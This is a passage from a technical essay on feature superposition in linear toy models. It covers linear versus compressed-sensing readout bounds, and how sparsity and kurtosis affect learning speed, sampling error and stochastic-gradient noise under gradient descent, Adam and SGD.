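In the 1,000-dimensional example, one can construct such an input for any given feature by activating the ten others whose directions have the largest dot products with that feature's direction. The absent feature then has a reading of about 1.06, more than it would normally have if it were present. But there are about 3 × 10^33 ways to choose ten features out of 10,000, and random inputs almost never activate such a combination.

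Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves a bound for the typical case. For any fixed set of k active features and random directions, a width of order k log n is enough to keep all errors below ε with high probability. In the example, with ten active features and no noise, the bound on the chance of an error above 0.5 is 7.5%, while the true chance is well under 1%.

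Nonlinear decoders can do better than linear ones even when they must work on every input. Compressed sensing, a field of signal processing, studies how to recover a sparse vector from a small number of linear measurements. A standard decoder picks the vector x with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed h. With suitable encoders, it exactly recovers every x with at most k nonzero entries from a width of order k log(n/k). For k = 10 and n = 10,000, k log(n/k) is about 69 and k² log n is about 920, before multiplying by constants that differ between the two results.

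A ReLU after the readout does not close this gap. Garg and colleagues show that their lower bound still holds when features are 0 or 1 and the readout only has to place each one on the correct side of a threshold. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function to each output does not change how the required width scales, because such a function never reverses the order of two readings. If an absent feature can have a higher reading than a present one, no threshold separates them after the function is applied. The ReLU helps so much under squared error because it removes small errors, which a yes-or-no score already doesn't count.

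These worst-case guarantees do not depend on covariance. Borobia and colleagues point out that whether a threshold can always detect a feature depends on which sets of features can be active together and on the smallest value an active feature can take, but not on how often each input occurs. Sparsity here has to mean a strict limit k on the number of active features. A small p is not enough, because independent features with p = 0.001 have a small but nonzero chance of all being active at once.

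## Finite data and stochastic training

So far, training has meant reaching the minimum of the exact expected loss. Real training uses a limited number of examples, usually a few at a time, and stops after a limited number of steps. Elhage and colleagues allow for this with the proviso "if optimized well enough". The proviso matters more for sparse features, because a linear model needs more steps and more examples to learn them.

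### How long it takes to learn a feature

Any optimizer that receives only exact gradients, including exact gradient descent, follows the same path on sparse and dense data with the same means and covariances. In Saxe and colleagues' training equations for a two-layer linear network, the data appear only as correlation matrices. For linear autoencoders, *A Mechanism for Producing Aligned Latent Spaces with Autoencoders* (2021) proves that, from a suitable starting point, the weight matrices remain polynomials in the second-moment matrix at every step.

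If the variances differ, so does the speed. Suppose a tied model gives a feature a dimension to itself. The feature has importance I and variance v, and its direction has squared length s. With the bias at its best value, the loss is Iv(1 − s)². Each step of gradient descent with a small learning rate η then increases s by about 8ηIv × s(1 − s). Growth is slow while s is close to zero, speeds up, and slows again near 1. Getting from s_0 to s_1 takes about

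(1/(8ηIv)) × ln[s_1(1 − s_0) / (s_0(1 − s_1))]

steps, so the time is inversely proportional to the variance. Saxe and colleagues found the same relation for networks with separate weight matrices, where the time to learn a component is inversely proportional to its strength in the correlation between inputs and targets. Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper (2018), in *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*, extended the analysis to linear autoencoders, where the strength is an eigenvalue of the input covariance. Their formulas also approximated training on two sets of real images, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

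Choosing between features of similar importance takes longer still. If a model has stored a less important feature in place of a more important one, it can swap them by rotating through overlapping arrangements, as described earlier. The tangent of the rotation angle grows by a factor of about e^(2ηvΔ) per step, where Δ is the difference in importance. In the first experiment of Elhage and colleagues, with the largest importance set to 1, the fifth and sixth features have importances 0.240 and 0.168. With a learning rate of 0.1, the approximate numbers of steps are:

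| p | Learning the most important feature (s from 0.001 to 0.99) | Replacing the sixth feature with the fifth (angle from 6° to 84°) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 3,800 |
| 0.1 | 470 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 4,300 | 97,000 |
| 0.001 | 43,000 | 960,000 |

If training stopped after 100,000 steps, the fifth and sixth features could still overlap at p = 0.001 but not at p = 1. Dense features with the same variance as the sparse ones, 0.000333, would be learned just as slowly, so sparsity would only appear to have caused superposition in the linear model.

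A learning rate 250 times as large would make up for the smaller variance, but the bias limits how large the learning rate can be. The loss has the same curvature in the bias at every p, and with a learning rate above 1, the bias for a feature of importance 1 overshoots by more at each step. Subtracting the means beforehand and leaving out the bias avoids this problem, as does giving the bias its own learning rate.

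### What Adam changes

Most neural networks are trained with Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) or a variant of it. Adam keeps running averages of each gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Multiplying all gradients by a constant therefore leaves the steps unchanged. With exact gradients, a 250-fold drop in the weight gradients would have almost no effect on Adam's steps.

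Adam also helps when some features are much rarer than others. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, studied a linear model that predicts the next word under squared error, without a narrow layer. Gradient descent learns each input word at a rate proportional to the word's frequency, which in text falls roughly as 1/rank. For a vocabulary of d words, the number of steps gradient descent needs to reduce the excess loss to a fraction ε of its initial value grows as d^(1−ε). For sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, the number grows as √d. Sign descent is therefore about 100 times faster for common vocabulary sizes, but it scales worse than gradient descent when frequencies fall faster than 1/rank.

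*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) had reported the same pattern in transformers, image classifiers and linear models. With gradient descent, the loss fell more slowly on rare words than on common ones, and Adam was less affected. The effect appears even in linear models, so a difference between rare and common features during training is not evidence of superposition.

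### Estimating variances from a sample

When a linear model trains on N examples, its average loss has the same formula as before, with the sample's means and covariances in place of the true ones. The best linear model for the sample is therefore only as good as these estimates.

Kurtosis matters at this point. If a feature has mean zero, its estimated variance is the average of N values of x². A single x² has variance E[x⁴] − v² = (κ − 1)v², where κ is the kurtosis, so the relative error of the estimate is about

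√((κ − 1)/N).

At N = 10,000, the relative standard error of the estimated variance is 1.4% for a Gaussian feature and 9.9% for the matched feature that is active on one input in a hundred. The sparse feature appears about 100 times in such a sample, give or take 10, so its estimated variance is typically off by about 10%.

An error of this size can change which feature the model stores. Suppose two features are equally important, one has 5% more variance, and the model can store only one. With 10,000 examples, the sample variances are in the wrong order about 0.7% of the time for Gaussian features and 36% of the time for sparse features with kurtosis 100. A 1% chance of a wrong order requires about 9,100 examples for the Gaussian features and 450,000 for the sparse ones. However, storing the wrong feature adds only 5% of one feature's variance to the expected loss.

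In the toy-model experiment, the gap between the fifth and sixth features is wider. They swap only if the sample underestimates the fifth feature's variance by at least 30% relative to the sixth's. Keeping the chance of a swap below 1% takes about 70 examples at p = 1 and about 160,000 at p = 0.001.

### Accidental correlations

Features that are independent in the population are usually slightly correlated in a sample, so the best linear model for the sample can mix them. For two independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance in a sample of size N has a typical error of 1/√N, whatever their kurtosis. At N = 10,000 this is 0.01.

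How much the features mix depends on how this covariance compares with the difference between the sample variances. With one hidden dimension and equal importances, the best direction makes an angle θ with the first feature's axis, where

tan 2θ = 2 × (sample covariance) / (difference in sample variances).

If the angle is zero, the model stores one feature and ignores the other. At 45° it mixes them equally. The three matched distributions give very different results:

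| Distribution of each feature | Typical error in each variance | Typical error in the covariance | Angle to the nearest feature axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | 0 | 0.01 | 45° |
| Gaussian | 0.014 | 0.01 | anything from 0 to 45°, equally likely |
| 0 with probability 0.99, else ±10 | 0.099 | 0.01 | below 10° in about 80% of samples |

These figures assume that the means are known to be zero. The dense coin features mix completely because their sample variances are identical, so any accidental covariance determines the direction. The sparse features hardly mix because the difference between their sample variances is usually much larger than their covariance, which is exactly zero in about 47% of samples. In this example, a linear model trained on a finite sample overlaps rare features less than dense ones.

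This changes when each feature has appeared only once or twice. If two features each appear once, in the same example, they are perfectly correlated in the sample, and a linear model that stores them gives them the same direction. The correlation is accidental, so sharing a direction does not help on new inputs.

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) studied ReLU-output models with two hidden dimensions, using 10,000 features with p = 0.001 and inputs rescaled to length 1. When trained on few examples, the models memorized them, representing the examples instead of the features as the corners of a polygon. In principle, such a model can memorize any number of orthogonal examples. A linear model with two hidden dimensions can explain only a share 2/(T − 1) of the variance of T such examples, or half when T = 5. The number of hidden dimensions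 therefore still limits what a linear model can store when the sample is small.

In a comment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn reported that models trained at different sparsities began to learn features that generalize once each feature had appeared about ten times. Henighan and colleagues note that very sparse features make gradients much noisier. They trained with 50,000 updates, each computed on the full data set.

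### Noise in small batches

Training on large data sets usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch. The batch gradient is correct on average, but its variance involves squares of the single-input gradients. These squares contain products of up to four feature values, so the variance depends on the features' fourth moments.

Perko (2023), in *Unlocking optimal batch size schedules using continuous-time control and perturbation theory*, derives the formula for a linear regression with one weight. If the weight is a distance δ from its best value, the input has mean zero and the loss is half the squared error, the average gradient is vδ. For a batch of B examples, the variance of the gradient is

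[(κ − 1)v²δ² + vσ²] / B,

where σ² is the variance of any noise in the target. Without target noise, the relative error of the gradient is √((κ − 1)/B), the same formula as for an estimated variance. At p = 0.01, about 72% of batches of 32 examples do not contain a given feature at all. *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (2026) analyses a least-squares model with such empty batches. Their gradient is zero, but if the optimizer uses momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps, the weights keep drifting.

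Perko's formula covers the simplest reconstruction task, in which a single weight c has to learn to output x' = cx. Its best value is 1, and there is no target noise. If training uses one example at a time, each step multiplies the average squared distance from the best value by

1 − 2ηv + η²κv².

The average squared distance shrinks only if η is below 2/(κv). It shrinks fastest at η = 1/(κv), where each step multiplies it by 1 − 1/κ. For the matched distributions, all with v = 1, reducing it a hundredfold at this rate takes one step with coins, 12 with Gaussian features and about 460 with the sparse feature. The exact gradient would find the best weight in one step in all three cases. At the sparse feature's best learning rate of 0.01, the first example containing the feature moves the weight exactly to its best value, so all of the delay comes from waiting for the feature to appear.

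A similar limit applies in larger linear regressions. *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle* (2026) describes the standard condition that the learning rate stay below a constant divided by R². If the kurtosis is at most κ in every direction, R² can be κ times the total variance of the inputs. *Parallelizing Stochastic Gradient Descent for Least Squares Regression* (2016) uses the same kind of fourth-moment bound to analyse training in batches.

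This limit rules out the 250-fold increase in learning rate for single-example training. In the toy data with the means subtracted, κv rises from 0.15 at p = 1 to 0.6 at p = 0.001, so the largest stable learning rate for a single weight falls by a factor of four. Larger batches relax the limit because κ becomes 1 + (κ − 1)/B.

Noise also reduces Adam's advantage. Kingma and Ba point out that Adam takes smaller steps when gradients are noisy relative to their average. For a single weight on the centred toy data, the average step shrinks by a factor of about √(1 + (κ − 1)/B) with batch size B, if the running averages are long enough. Going from p = 1 to p = 0.001 slows Adam about 32-fold with single examples, but only about 1.7-fold with batches of 1,024.

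### Overlap left over from noise

Slow or noisy training could also change which solution a linear model reaches. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that SGD mainly changed how long each component took to learn, and the networks still learned the components in order of strength. They also found that without target noise, the weights settle at the same solution as under exact gradient descent. Their theory assumes Gaussian inputs, so it does not directly cover sparse features.

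A model that compresses its inputs always has some noise at the optimum, because the features it drops still cause errors. These errors keep pushing the dropped features' directions away from zero, which creates small overlaps with the stored features. For centred, independent features with equal variances and a small learning rate, the typical size of the dot product between a dropped feature's direction and a stored one's is about

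I_d × √(ηv / (B(I_s − I_d))),

where I_d and I_s are the importances of the dropped and the stored feature. Kurtosis does not appear, because the noise comes from products of two different features, whose variance depends only on the features' own variances.

In the toy-model experiment, training with a learning rate of 0.1 and single-example batches gives a typical overlap between the fifth and sixth features of 0.057 at p = 1 and 0.004 at p = 0.001. At a fixed learning rate, the overlap shrinks as features become rarer. It raises the expected loss at every p, and gradually lowering the learning rate removes it.
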